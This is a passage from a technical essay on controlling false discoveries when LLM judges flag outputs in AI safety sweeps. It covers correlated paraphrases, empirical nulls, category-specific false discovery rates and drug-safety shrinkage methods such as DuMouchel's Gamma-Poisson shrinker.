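where q is the target, π₀ is the share of null sites, and L is the share of null sites with p-values at or below BH's final cut-off, divided by that cut-off. At any fixed cut-off, L averages 1 for continuous p-values, however strongly the sites are correlated. Correlation can therefore change the FDR only through the link between L and the cut-off that the data select. In a bad sweep of the template example, L is about 7.8.

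Sun finds that weak correlation has only a small effect on the mean false discovery proportion (FDP). When the root-mean-square correlation between test scores is 0.1, the mean typically moves by about 1% of its usual value, but the standard deviation of the FDP is about 60% of that value. *On empirical distribution function of high-dimensional Gaussian vector components* (2012) calls this wider spread the "curse of dependence".

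Sun's approximation assumes that BH lists a sizeable fraction of all the cases. Chen (2014), in *Consistent FDR estimation for adaptive multiple testing Normal means*, needs a similar condition and a limit on the average correlation to prove that the FDP settles near the FDR as the number of tests grows. A sweep for rare failures doesn't fit the condition on list size well. The list in the example has 34 of 10,000 sites, and Sun leaves such sparse cases as an open question. If a study had hundreds of false discoveries in blocks of 20, the blocks would partly average out, but the expected number of false discoveries in the example is less than a tenth of one block.

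### Estimating the null from the data

Correlation can make the z-values in one dataset spread out too much or too little, even if each null z-value has exactly the right distribution. If their standard deviation is 1.10 instead of 1, more than twice as many null cases fall below −3. Efron's remedy is the empirical null. The evaluator fits a normal curve to the central peak of the histogram, assuming that nearly all the cases there are null, and uses that curve in place of the theoretical null. The width of the peak shows whether the z-values in that dataset are spread too widely or too narrowly.

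The choice between the theoretical and empirical null can greatly change the number of findings. In the breast cancer study, BH at 10% found 107 genes with the theoretical null and none with the empirical one. In an HIV study with an unusually narrow peak, switching to the empirical null raised the count from 22 to 180. The empirical null also makes lfdr estimates less precise. In one of Efron's simulations, it raised the typical error in the estimated lfdr at a z-value of 3 from about 8% to 25%.

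Sun and Stephens (2018) object in *Solving the Empirical Bayes Normal Means Problem with Correlated Noise* that correlation mainly widens the "shoulders" of the distribution, where z-values are moderately large, rather than the tails. They repeatedly compared two random groups of liver samples, so that no gene had a real difference. In one comparison, the middle of the histogram of z-values looked like a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1.6. Independent draws from that curve would put about 43 of 10,000 genes beyond the Bonferroni threshold, but no genes were beyond it. Using an empirical null that wide would therefore miss real effects in the tails.

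Sun and Stephens show that correlated noise distorts the estimate of the prior, on which all the pooled results depend. Four standard empirical Bayes programs overestimated the spread of real effects when the noise was wider than assumed and underestimated it when the noise was narrower. The programs' estimates of the null share were especially poor. Sun and Stephens' own program, cashr, estimates the shape of the correlated noise together with the prior.

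Sun later used cashr to estimate the FDP of individual BH lists. In 1,000 simulated datasets with realistic gene correlations, the estimates correlated with the true FDP at 0.96, though they were usually somewhat too high. In a leukemia study where BH at 10% had listed 1,579 genes, Sun estimated that 54% were false discoveries.

### What carries over to flag counts

With flag counts, too, the average can be stable while the list is unstable, because Sun's formula holds for any p-values. (With discrete counts, L averages at most 1.) The reassurance about tails doesn't apply to flag counts, because it relies on normally distributed noise, for which extreme values at different sites are nearly independent unless the correlation is close to perfect. In the template example, sites share three flags just as fully as they share one.

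A higher judge error rate on one topic raises the probability of high flag counts proportionally more than that of low ones. If the error rate is 2.1% instead of 0.2%, a null site on that topic is about seven times as likely to have at least one flag, but nearly 600 times as likely to have three or more.

An empirical null based on the most common counts can miss uneven judge errors. In the earlier example, the judge's error rate was 0.1% at most null sites and 2.1% at one in 20. Estimating a single rate from the ratio of one-flag to no-flag sites would give about 0.14%, below the true average of 0.2%. A null distribution with that rate would make three flags look even more convincing, although most sites with three flags are null.

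The warning about the prior does apply here. In the worked example, the number of sites with no flags gives an estimate of 85 unsafe sites, with a standard error of about 34. If sites with the same template share judge errors, the standard error rises to about 145, which makes the estimate too imprecise to be useful.

The estimated lfdr at two flags also becomes unreliable. On average, 45 null sites still have exactly two flags, but they now come in blocks of 20. In about 11% of sweeps, no null sites have two flags, so all of the roughly 27 two-flag sites are unsafe. In another 8%, at least 100 null sites have two flags. With exactly 100, the evaluator would see 127 two-flag sites and estimate an lfdr of 45/127, or 35%, although 79% of those sites are null. The estimate falls as the true share of null sites rises, as it does when the judge's error rate is underestimated.

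### Guarantees for dependent sites

BH's guarantee holds when sites are independent, and Yoav Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli proved in 2001 that it also holds under a form of positive dependence. Under this condition, a higher count at one null site never makes high counts elsewhere less likely. The template example meets the condition. A judge that had to pick the worst output in each batch would violate it, because a flag at one site would prevent flags at others.

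*A central limit theorem for the Benjamini-Hochberg false discovery proportion* (2021) notes that the condition also fails for correlated two-sided tests, which look for differences in either direction. Sun describes a 2026 counterexample by Dobriban for such tests, in which the FDR exceeds 1.04% with a 1% target. Only high counts matter in a sweep, so its tests are one-sided, and positive dependence is usually a reasonable assumption.

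For other kinds of dependence, the Benjamini–Yekutieli (BY) procedure runs BH with a smaller target,

q / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N).

At N = 10,000 the sum is about 9.8, so a 5% target becomes 0.51%. Sites with three flags would qualify only if about 300 sites had that many. BY therefore lists only the 14 or so sites with four or more flags, the same sites Bonferroni lists. *Differentially Private False Discovery Rate Control* (2018) points out that BY can be stricter than Bonferroni. If only five sites had four flags and none had more, Bonferroni would list all five and BY would list none.

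The method in *A Discrete Modification of the Benjamini-Yekutieli Procedure* (Döhler, 2016) reduces this loss by allowing for discrete counts, as Heyse's method does for BH. On the British reports of amnesia, BY flagged 19 drugs, the discrete version 21 and ordinary BH 24. Like Heyse's method, the discrete version wouldn't change the list in the worked example. Döhler doesn't recommend either version of BY for drug safety, and agrees with a reviewer that treating such data as independent may be preferable.

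BY seems a poor choice for a safety sweep too. It protects against forms of dependence that are unlikely there but finds 18 fewer unsafe sites, and its guarantee still covers only the average FDP.

### Testing templates instead of prompts

A more direct solution is to test each template as a unit, so that a shared error counts once. The evaluator can multiply the smallest p-value among a template's 20 paraphrases by 20, which gives a valid p-value for the template however the paraphrases depend on each other. BH then runs on 500 templates instead of 10,000 prompts.

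In the example, a template is listed if any of its paraphrases has four flags. Each unsafe template has a 95% chance of being listed, so the list contains 4.8 of the five on average, and about 0.2% of sweeps include a null template. Lowering the threshold to three flags would also find nearly all the unsafe templates, but 7% of sweeps would then include a null one.

If the 100 unsafe prompts were instead scattered across 100 templates, the method would find about as many of them as ordinary BH does. A block of shared errors would then add one false entry to a list of about 32 templates. The list wouldn't show which paraphrase fails, but the team could easily find that out with fresh outputs.

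Testing each template's total flags against a Poisson distribution would be a serious mistake. With fully shared errors, a single judge error produces 20 flags, and about 47 null templates would have at least that many. The test would count each of these totals as overwhelming evidence against the null, because a null template should average only two flags in its 1,000 outputs.

### How much information a cluster contains

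For averages such as the overall flag rate, the usual correction is the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of sites in a cluster and ρ is the correlation within it. Dividing the number of sites by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With 20 paraphrases and a correlation of 1, the 10,000 sites are worth only 500.

Published estimates of the correlation vary widely:

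| Source | What forms a cluster | Correlation | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DiagnosticIQ* | About 45 questions built from one maintenance rule | About 0.9 | About 40 |
| *Who Gets Named* | 20 answers to one prompt, from four models | 0.26 | 5.9 |
| *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* | About 859 questions in one subject | 0.001 (median) | 1.9 (median) |

In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, correcting for correlation widens a typical margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured the correlation in the difference between two models' scores. It was usually tiny, but for one pair of models it reached 0.036, which gives a design effect of 31.5 because each subject contains so many questions. A team that clusters by broad category therefore can't ignore a small correlation.

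Asking the same judge to rate an item again adds little information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* reports correlations of 0.50 to 0.93 between repeated ratings of one item on a benchmark. At those correlations, ten ratings provide only as much information as one to two independent ratings.

Kaur warns that the design effect only corrects a variance, so putting the effective sample size into a binomial formula gives a rough answer. The approximation is poor for the chance of three flags at a site, which depends on the tail of the distribution. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model for such probabilities.

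Applying the design effect can also widen error bars that should shrink, as it would in a comparison between models that all answer the same prompts. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, notes that differences between prompts cancel out of such a comparison. The same is true of a sweep that compares a new model with its predecessor on identical prompts.

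Resampling whole clusters needs no formula. *Who Gets Named* draws prompts with replacement, keeping all the answers to each one, and repeats the analysis 10,000 times. A safety team could do the same with templates to see how much the estimated prior or the length of the list varies. But resampling can only reuse errors that occurred, so in the 93% of sweeps without a block of false discoveries, it would not show that one was possible.

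### Finding clusters from the text

To use these methods, we need to know which prompts belong together, and benchmarks often don't record this. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) infer the clusters from the prompts' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Their Bayesian model treats the number of clusters as unknown, groups the most similar prompts and gives each cluster a single success rate. The overall score is the average across clusters, so 50 versions of one attack count no more than a single version of another.

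One test of a statistical model that accounts for correlation between prompts used four sets of attacks and two small language models, with 25 outputs per prompt. Treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. The statistical model also predicted held-out results better, reducing the average error by 4% to 73%. On one set of attacks, the raw success rates were 31% against one language model and 21% against the other, but the corrected rates were 26% and 24%. Most of the apparent difference therefore came from how many versions of each attack the benchmark contained.

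The corrected intervals are often narrower than the uncorrected ones, although reducing the effective sample size would normally widen them. The interval for the first of those attack rates narrowed from 22–40% to 24–28%. This is probably because the model includes only uncertainty about the clusters in this benchmark, not the variation from different clusters that another benchmark might have contained.

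A sweep would need a different version of the model, because a single rate per cluster hides isolated failures. If one of 20 paraphrases had a flag rate of 4% and the rest 0.2%, the cluster's rate would be 0.39%. Llewellyn and colleagues suggest extending the model to let rates vary within clusters. The model also assumes that all similarity within a cluster comes from a shared true rate, so a judge error shared across the cluster would look like a real weakness.

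### When every p-value shares one calibration set

Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) deal with shared calibration in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*. They want to find which documents a developer used to train a model. Each document gets a score for how familiar it seems to the model, and they compare this with the scores of n documents known not to be in the training data. If c of those score at least as high, the p-value is

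(1 + c) / (n + 1).

The p-values are correlated because they all use the same n documents. Niu and colleagues prove that BH still keeps the FDR at or below its target if the calibration documents and the unused target documents are exchangeable, even after conditioning on the scores of the documents that were used. If exchangeability holds only approximately, the limit on the FDR rises by at most δ, the most that the departure changes the probability of any event. Since δ covers all the scores jointly, many small departures could add up to a large δ.

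In the three case studies that used BH with a 10% target, the measured FDR stayed below 10% in the main experiments. BH found at most 13% of the scientific papers used in initial training, but about 75% of the medical records used in later fine-tuning when half the records tested had been used. The experiments drew new target documents each time but kept the same calibration set, so they don't show how much the FDP would change with a different calibration set.

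The guarantee depends on a representative calibration set. When Niu and colleagues put too many long answers in the medical calibration set, the FDR exceeded 10% in collections where only a tenth of the records had been used. The calibration set would also be unrepresentative if a sweep were calibrated on individually written control prompts but run on blocks of paraphrases, because the tested prompts would share errors among themselves and the controls would not.

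When flags are rare, this kind of calibration needs many control prompts. Suppose the sites in the worked example are independent again, and the evaluator runs 10,000 harmless control prompts with 50 outputs each. In about one calibration in five, no control has three flags, so the p-value for three flags is 0.0001 and BH at 5% lists the usual 34 sites. In most of the other calibrations, at least one control has three flags, the p-value is at least 0.0002, and the list is empty. Even the sites with four flags are usually left off, because there are too few of them for BH to list at a p-value of 0.0001, the lowest that 10,000 controls can give.

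Assuming that judge errors follow a Poisson distribution would solve this, since half a million control outputs would then be enough to estimate the error rate to within about 6%. But the p-values would depend on that assumption, which fails if the judge's error rate varies by topic.

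## When different categories should share one analysis

Judges' error rates do vary by topic. Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, had people label 1,250 responses from two OpenAI models for four kinds of harm, then gave the same responses to two language-model judges. Their results imply these false-positive rates:

| Kind of harm | GPT-5 as judge | DeepSeek V3.1 as judge |
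|---|---|---|
| Violence | 9.7% | 1.9% |
| Hate | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Self-harm | 3.5% | 0.6% |
| Sexual content | 1.9% | 0.7% |

GPT-5 was five times as likely to flag a safe response for violence as for sexual content. DeepSeek's worst category was hate, so the pattern depends on the judge as well as the topic. Real failures also varied by category. Harmful sexual prompts got a harmful response of the same kind 25% of the time, compared with 7% to 11% for the other categories.

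A pooled lfdr assumes that the sites are exchangeable, because it gives every site with the same number of flags the same probability of being null. The evaluator knows each prompt's category before the sweep starts, so they could instead analyse each category separately. This removes the assumption but leaves less data for each estimate, so the choice is a trade-off between bias and variance.

### The same three flags in two categories

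Suppose the 10,000 sites in the worked example are 2,000 prompts about weapons and 8,000 about fraud. The judge wrongly flags 0.6% of safe outputs about weapons and 0.1% of those about fraud, so the average is still 0.2%. In both categories, 1% of the sites are unsafe, and those sites have the usual flag rate of 4%.

| | Weapons | Fraud | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe sites with three or more flags | 6.5 | 25.9 | 32.3 |
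| Null sites with three or more flags | 7.1 | 0.2 | 7.3 |
| True FDR of that list | 52% | 0.6% | 18% |
| lfdr at two flags | 92% | 30% | 74% |
| lfdr at three flags | 65% | 1% | 27% |

An evaluator who assumed a 0.2% error rate everywhere would estimate the list's FDR at 3.9%. The true FDR is 18%, and nearly all the false discoveries are about weapons.

Correcting the null distribution for the mixture of error rates would give a pooled lfdr of 27% at three flags. That is right for three-flag sites on average, but far too low for weapons and far too high for fraud.

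Efron (2008), in *Simultaneous Inference*, proves a simple relation between the pooled and separate rates. For a site in category A with x flags,

lfdr_A(x) = Pr(null | A, x) = Pr(null and A | x) / Pr(A | x).

The numerator equals Pr(null | x) × Pr(A | null, x), and Pr(null | x) is the pooled lfdr. Therefore

lfdr_A(x) = lfdr(x) × Pr(A | null, x) / Pr(A | x).

The ratio on the right is the category's share of null sites with x flags divided by its share of all sites with x flags. Weapons prompts make up 98% of null sites with three flags but only 41% of all sites with three flags, so the ratio is 2.4, which raises the pooled 27% to 65%. The same relation holds for the tail FDR if "x flags" is replaced with "at least x flags".

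### A brain scan analysed two ways

Efron's main example comes from a study that compared brain scans of six dyslexic children with those of six other children. The researchers computed a z-value at each of 15,443 locations. Applying BH to all the locations together, with a 10% target, produced 198 discoveries.

Efron then divided the brain into a front and a back half and ran BH on each. This gave 281 discoveries in the front half and none in the back, where the combined analysis had listed nine. Large z-values were much more common in the front, so the separate analysis lowered the cut-off there from 3.02 to 2.69. The nine large values in the back were about as many as chance would produce.

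Efron gives reasons to doubt that the separate analysis is correct. These results used the theoretical null, and the whole distribution of z-values was shifted upwards in the front half compared with the back. With an empirical null for each half, the front's lfdr at high z-values was only about 6% lower than the combined one. The front's longer tail made large z-values look more convincing, but because of the shift, null locations there also produced more of them.

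The dividing line was arbitrary too. Efron (2010), *The Future of Indirect Evidence*, plots the z-values from the back of the brain to the front. They form a wave, and most of the 281 discoveries come from its crest. Both low and high z-values rise there, which could reflect a bias in the scanner or a difference between the two groups of children throughout that region. In the earlier paper, a separate analysis of the 1,956 locations around the crest, with their own empirical null, made no discoveries.

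A safety team could meet the same problem if its judge flags safe outputs too often on a whole topic. A separate analysis of that topic needs its own null, because splitting the topic off while keeping the average error rate would produce more false discoveries, as the theoretical null may have done in the front half.

### What separation costs

Dividing a sweep weakens Bonferroni's guarantee. If the evaluator splits 10,000 sites into two halves and controls the family-wise error rate at 5% in each, the error rate for the full sweep roughly doubles.

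Running separate analyses is less of a problem for FDR because FDR is a proportion. If 5% of the weapons list and 5% of the fraud list are false, then 5% of the combined list is false too. Efron proves this for the Bayesian FDR and shows that it holds approximately for the expected FDP when the lists are reasonably long. His simulations of separate BH analyses gave the same result, but he had no exact proof for finite samples. He also notes that the argument fails when the expected number of discoveries is very small.

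That exception matters for a sweep with many small categories. Suppose no site is unsafe, the judge's error rate is 0.2% everywhere, and the evaluator runs BH at 5% separately on each of 100 categories of 100 sites. In a category that small, one site with three flags is enough to produce a discovery. Each category has only a 1.5% chance of a false discovery, well below the 5% target, but the chance of at least one across the sweep is 79%. A single BH analysis of all 10,000 sites would produce any false discoveries in only 4% of sweeps.

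Small categories also give poor estimates. Efron warns that a class with fewer than a few hundred cases may be too small for a fully separate analysis. He suggests at least ten expected cases beyond the cut-off to keep the typical error of an estimated tail FDR below about 30%. In the original worked example, 0.34% of sites have three or more flags, so a category would need about 3,000 sites to reach that number.

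His theorem avoids this problem if the category shares its null distribution with the rest of the sweep. The evaluator keeps the pooled lfdr and estimates only the ratio. Suppose a category contains 1% of the sites in the original example but six of the 72 sites with two flags, or 8.3%. The pooled lfdr at two flags is 62%, so the category's own lfdr is about 62% × 1/8.3, or 7.5%.

A count of six is still noisy, so Efron fits a smooth curve to the category's share across all scores. He tested this on simulated data with 5,000 cases, 50 of them in the small category. At a typical score for a real effect, the error in the logarithm of the category's lfdr was 1.6 times the error for the pooled lfdr. Estimating the category's lfdr from its 50 cases alone would have made the error about ten times as large.

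### Comparing the categories before pooling

Nearly all the sites with no flags or one flag are null, so their counts show whether the judge treats the categories alike:

| | Weapons | Fraud | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites with no flags | 1,470 | 7,545 | 9,014 |
| Sites with one flag | 445 | 398 | 844 |
| One-flag sites per no-flag site | 0.303 | 0.053 | 0.094 |
| Implied judge error rate | 0.61% | 0.11% | 0.19% |

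The separate columns differ by a factor of nearly six, even though the combined column would reassure an evaluator who expected 0.2%. Weapons prompts are 16% of the sites with no flags and 53% of those with one. Both figures would be close to 20% if the two categories had the same null distribution and nearly the same share of unsafe sites. Efron applies the same reasoning to the brain data, where the front half's share of locations rises steadily even among z-values near zero.

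This check takes little work and should come before any pooled analysis, but it can miss differences in small categories. In a category of 100 null sites, about nine would have one flag if the error rate were 0.2%, and about 16 if it were 0.4%. These counts can vary by three or four by chance, or by more if paraphrases share errors, so the evaluator could easily overlook a doubling of the error rate. The check also doesn't distinguish judge errors from widespread real failures, so each category still needs its own control prompts or a person to read some of its flagged outputs.

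Categories with the same judge error rate can still have different shares of unsafe sites. Efron tests for this with a logistic regression that predicts a case's category from its score. If the null distributions match and the local false discovery rate is the same in both categories, the slope should be zero.

In a study of 10,100 genes, Efron applied the test to 40 that the gene p53 is known to activate. The slope was 4.5 standard errors from zero. A pooled FDR analysis of the whole study had found only one significant gene, but six of the 40 had an lfdr below 0.10 once Efron adjusted for their class. The pooled analysis had made them look less significant by combining them with thousands of less promising genes.

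### Between full pooling and full separation

An evaluator can use the category to calculate each site's lfdr and then ignore it when making the list. Cai and Sun, in *Simultaneous Testing of Grouped Hypotheses*, propose ranking all sites together by their category-specific lfdr and applying the averaging rule to that single ranking. They prove that, when the distributions are known, this approach misses the fewest real effects for a given overall FDR in large samples. In the weapons and fraud example it gives:

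| Method | Flags needed, weapons | Flags needed, fraud | Unsafe sites listed | Null sites listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same cut-off for both | 3 | 3 | 32 | 7.3 |
| Separate analyses, 5% target | 5 | 3 | 27 | 0.2 |
| One ranking, 5% target | 4 | 3 | 29 | 0.7 |
| One ranking, 20% target | 4 | 2 | 50 | 10.1 |

The last list has an FDR of 17%, slightly below that of the first, and includes 18 more unsafe sites because two flags are enough for inclusion in the fraud category. However, FDRs can differ between categories under this ranking. With the 5% target, about 16% of the weapons entries are false, so a team that reports on weapons separately should state that figure as well as the overall one.

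Cai and Sun also analysed 7,867 California schools to find unusual gaps in maths results between richer and poorer students. Large schools had much more widely spread z-values, even in the central range where most schools should be null. At a 10% target, the pooled analysis selected 486 schools, including 249 of the 837 large ones. Ranking by group-specific lfdr selected 282, of which 72 were large, and analysing each group separately selected 273. Most of the correction came from using the right null for each group, and the joint ranking added a few more selections.

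A sensible compromise for a safety sweep is to measure the null distribution separately in each category but share the distribution of flags at unsafe sites across categories. Thousands of null sites provide evidence about the judge's errors, but the weapons category has only about six unsafe sites with three or more flags, too few to estimate their flag rates well.

Sharing the unsafe distribution across categories is also an approximation. In the data from Hu and colleagues, GPT-5 caught 64% of the violent responses but only 41% of the sexual ones. If recall on fraud were lower by the same proportion, unsafe fraud sites would average 1.3 flags instead of 2, and the lfdr at three flags would rise from 1% to 2%. That change is small compared with the gap between 1% and 65% caused by the different null distributions.

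A hierarchical model can let the share of unsafe sites vary between categories. Sarkar and Zhao (2017), in *Local False Discovery Rate Based Methods for Multiple Testing*, add the possibility that a whole group is null. For example, suppose a category has a 30% chance of containing no unsafe sites, and a particular site would have a 10% chance of being null if the category did contain some. The site's overall chance of being null is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 37%.

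### Using other information about the prompts

Categories are one kind of covariate, a characteristic known before the test; others might be a prompt's length or its similarity to a known jailbreak. *Covariate-localized False Discovery Rates* (2026) extends the two-groups model so that both the share of null cases and the distribution of real effects can change with a covariate. The extended model uses the same null distribution for every case, so it wouldn't correct for a judge that makes more errors in the weapons category.

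Weighted BH brings such information into a frequentist test. *scikit-covtest* (2026), which documents a Python package, describes the usual version. The evaluator gives each site a non-negative weight, with the weights summing to the number of sites. Sites with more prior support get larger weights, and so a more favourable threshold. The evaluator then divides each p-value by its weight and runs ordinary BH.

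Suppose the judge's error rate is 0.2% everywhere, but 80 of the 100 unsafe sites are in one category of 2,000 prompts. The evaluator suspects this and gives those prompts a weight of 4 and the other 8,000 a weight of 0.25. With a 20% target, weighted BH would typically list two-flag sites in the suspect category and three-flag sites elsewhere. That list has about 54 unsafe sites and ten null ones, while unweighted BH finds only 32 unsafe sites. With a 5% target, the same weights do harm because three-flag sites outside the suspect category no longer qualify, and the number of unsafe sites found falls to 29.

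*Covariate Adaptive Family-wise Error Rate Control for Genome-Wide Association Studies* (2020) describes a way to set weights automatically, giving each case the reciprocal of its estimated probability of being null. When failures are rare, these weights are nearly equal and have almost no effect. In the example, 96% of the suspect category's sites and 99.75% of the other sites are null, so the weights would be 1.04 and 1.003.

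Another approach learns the weights from the data, but a category could then get a higher weight because of its own chance results. *Covariate powered cross-weighted multiple testing* (2017) avoids this by dividing the cases into independent groups, called folds, and using the other folds to set each fold's weights. Cases within a fold can depend on each other in any way, so a safety team should keep all paraphrases of a template in the same fold.

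The method also requires null p-values to be unrelated to the covariate. Using the average error rate in the weapons and fraud example would badly violate this, because a null weapons site is about 180 times as likely as a null fraud site to get three or more flags. The learned weights would then favour weapons because the judge makes more errors there. Calculating each p-value from its own category's error rate prevents this.

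### Categories chosen after the results

A team that chooses its categories after seeing the flags can make almost any site look convincing. In the original worked example, about 45 null sites have two flags. If someone finds ten of them that mention chemistry and puts them in a "chemistry" category with 190 other prompts, BH at 10% will list all ten. Among 200 null sites, we would expect 0.94 to have two or more flags, so the estimated false discovery rate is 0.94/10, or 9.4%, which is just within the target.

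Choosing among categories fixed in advance is safer but still needs a correction. Benjamini and Bogomolov (2011), in *Adjusting for selection bias in testing multiple families of hypotheses*, show that controlling the error rate separately in each family of tests, or once across all families, does not ensure control in the families an analyst selects because of their results. If a team reports only the categories with discoveries, every null category in the report has a false discovery proportion (FDP) of 100%.

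Their remedy is to reduce the target inside the selected families in proportion to the share selected. *Many Phenotypes without Many False Discoveries* (2015) builds a hierarchical procedure on this for genetics, which would work in a sweep as follows:

1. Calculate one p-value for each category with Simes' method. Sort its m site-level p-values, multiply the one at rank t by m/t, and take the smallest result.
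2. Run BH on the category p-values to select categories.
3. Run BH on the sites within each selected category, with the target multiplied by the share of categories selected.

Suppose a sweep has 50 categories of 200 sites each, the judge's error rate is 0.2% in every category, and five categories contain 20 unsafe sites each. If the evaluator named those five before the sweep, BH at 10% within each would typically list every site with two or more flags. Together, the lists would include about 59 unsafe sites and four null ones. If the evaluator instead selects the five by their results, the BH target within each falls to 1%. The lists then include only sites with three or more flags, and the total number of unsafe sites listed falls to about 32.

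The guarantee covers the average FDR across the selected categories, and dependence between sites can complicate it. *On Procedures Controlling the FDR for Testing Hierarchically Ordered Hypotheses* (2016) gives related procedures proven to control the FDR under positive dependence and under dependence confined to blocks. These procedures could suit prompts built from templates.

A safety team can also avoid the penalty by sampling again. It can use the first sweep to decide which categories to examine, or even how to define them, and then test those categories at the full 10% target using fresh outputs from all their prompts.

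## What drug-safety monitoring shows about shrinkage on sparse counts

Drug regulators have data much like a sweep's, but they can't draw fresh samples. The FDA, the US drug regulator, receives about two million reports a year of side effects, errors in use and faulty products. It began testing Bayesian methods for searching such reports in 1998. Later research has confirmed some of the suspected side effects and ruled out others, which provides some evidence of how well shrinkage works on real sparse counts.

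### The Gamma–Poisson shrinker

The method comes from the statistician William DuMouchel. In *Bayesian data mining in large frequency tables*, DuMouchel (1999) screened every combination of 1,398 drugs and 952 adverse events, about 1.3 million pairs. Most cells in a table like this contain no reports or only one. The method has five steps:

1. Calculate the expected count E for each pair, assuming that the drug and the event are unrelated. *Drug Adverse Event Detection in Health Plan Data* gives an example: if seizures are 1% of all diagnoses and an antifungal drug has 800 diagnoses, the expected number of seizures is eight.
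2. Assume that the actual count N follows a Poisson distribution with mean λE. The ratio λ is 1 if the drug and the event are unrelated.
3. Assume that the values of λ come from a mixture of two Gamma distributions, one for ordinary pairs and one for unusual pairs. Choose the mixture's five parameters to make the whole table of counts as probable as possible.
4. Update the mixture for each pair. A Gamma distribution with parameters α and β becomes one with parameters α + N and β + E, and the component that better predicted the count gains weight.
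5. Rank the pairs by the geometric mean of the updated distribution, or by its lower 5% limit, the value that λ exceeds with 95% probability.

In the worked example, a single Gamma prior gave sites with three flags an estimated rate of 1.6% instead of 3.7%. A mixture of two Gamma distributions could come very close to the true prior, because each component can narrow almost to a point.

More flexible priors may not improve the list much further. *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2026) describes simulations in which models with nonparametric priors estimated λ better than the traditional Bayesian models but had a similar FDR and found a similar share of the real signals.

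### One report against 0.01 expected

A drug-event pair with one report and an expected count of 0.01 has a raw ratio of 100. The software manual *GPS*, by Ahmed and Poncet, lists the prior that DuMouchel fitted in 1999. The prior gives 10% of its weight to an unusual component with α = 0.2 and β = 0.06, and 90% to an ordinary component with α = 1.4 and β = 1.8.

The chance of exactly one report is 2.8% under the unusual component and 0.77% under the ordinary one. The report therefore raises the weight of the unusual component from 10% to 29%. The mean of each updated component is (α + N)/(β + E), which is 17.1 for the unusual one and 1.3 for the ordinary one. The overall mean is

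0.29 × 17.1 + 0.71 × 1.3 ≈ 5.9.

The geometric mean, which gives less weight to very high values, is only 2.1.

The ratio shrinks this far because single reports are common among so many pairs. Out of 100,000 unrelated pairs with an expected count of 0.01, about 1,000 would have at least one report by chance, each with a raw ratio of 100 or more. Only about five would have two or more reports. A second or third report therefore changes the result dramatically, even if the raw ratio stays at 100:

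| Reports | Expected | Raw ratio | Geometric mean | Lower 5% limit | Chance that λ is 1 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 2.1 | 0.33 | 31% |
| 2 | 0.02 | 100 | 13 | 1.1 | 4% |
| 3 | 0.03 | 100 | 28 | 8.0 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 6 | 2.2 | 0.75 | 11% |

*Use of Screening Algorithms and Computer Systems to Efficiently Signal Higher-Than-Expected Combinations* (Szarfman, Machado and O'Neill, 2002) describes how the FDA used a later version of the method. A pair counted as a signal if its lower limit was at least 2. Of the 1.2 million pairs with any reports, about 41,000 (3.4%) met this threshold. Reviewers still had to remove known side effects.

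The amount of shrinkage depends on the database. CRAN's *Empirical Bayes Metrics with openEBGM* (2026), a software guide, fits the model to FDA reports that include many dietary supplements. Two pairs with a single report each have raw ratios of 132 and 2,776, but their geometric means are 1.26 and 1.27. When the expected count E is tiny, reducing it further hardly changes β + E, so the estimate barely rises.

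Only 24 of the 13,441 pairs reach a lower limit of 2. One pairs the probiotic Florastor with fungaemia, a fungal infection of the blood. That pair has six reports against 0.023 expected, and its lower limit is 5.8.

### Tests against known side effects

To evaluate these methods, researchers need drug-outcome pairs whose status they already know. *Leveraging the Variability of Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses to Improve Signal Detection Performances* describes a widely used reference set of 165 true pairs and 234 false ones, covering 181 drugs and four outcomes: kidney injury, liver injury, heart attack and gastrointestinal bleeding. The classifications come from a literature review and drug labels.

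Shrinkage scores separate true pairs of drug and side effect from false ones only modestly. *Combining a Pharmacological Network Model with a Bayesian Signal Detection Algorithm* tested two such scores on FDA reports from 2004 to 2009, measuring how often a random true pair scored higher than a random false one. Guessing would give 50%. On 158 pairs from the reference set, the result was 60% for DuMouchel's score and 62% for a similar Bayesian score. On 1,148 pairs from a database of labelled side effects, it was 66% and 67%. A method that also used pharmacological information did slightly better, with 63% on the first set and 71% on the second. The test didn't include raw ratios, so it can't show whether shrinkage improved the ranking.

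Direct comparisons with simple ratios show that the shrinker can be slow. In a test on ten confirmed drug–event pairs in the FDA's database, the reporting odds ratio, a simple comparison of proportions, flagged all ten, while the shrinker flagged seven. On average, the odds ratio signalled ten quarters before the drug left the market, and the shrinker 4.7 quarters before. But the test included no false pairs, so it couldn't measure false alarms and favoured whichever method had the loosest cut-off. In another comparison, on 16 drugs, a second simple method, the proportional reporting ratio, also flagged every pair that the shrinker did.

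The last row of the table shows how shrinkage can delay a real signal. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) tested a rule that flags a pair if it has at least three reports and the lower 95% limit of its proportional reporting ratio is above 1. With three reports against 0.5 expected, that limit would be about 1.9, so the rule would flag the pair. With DuMouchel's prior, the pair's shrunken lower limit is 0.75, below the FDA's cut-off of 2.

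When the raw ratio is 100, both rules require three reports. The European rule's minimum of three is a crude substitute for shrinkage, which may be one reason the simple method does well in practice.

EMA's *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010) applied this rule retrospectively to reports from 2003 to 2007. During that time, regulators added 405 medically important reactions to the official information for 191 products. The rule would have found 217 of them an average of 2.45 years earlier than the usual methods did. It would have found 79 later and missed 109 during the study period. Reviewers would have had to assess 1,561 signals, or 7.2 for each reaction found earlier. EMA concluded that statistical screening should supplement rather than replace the established methods.

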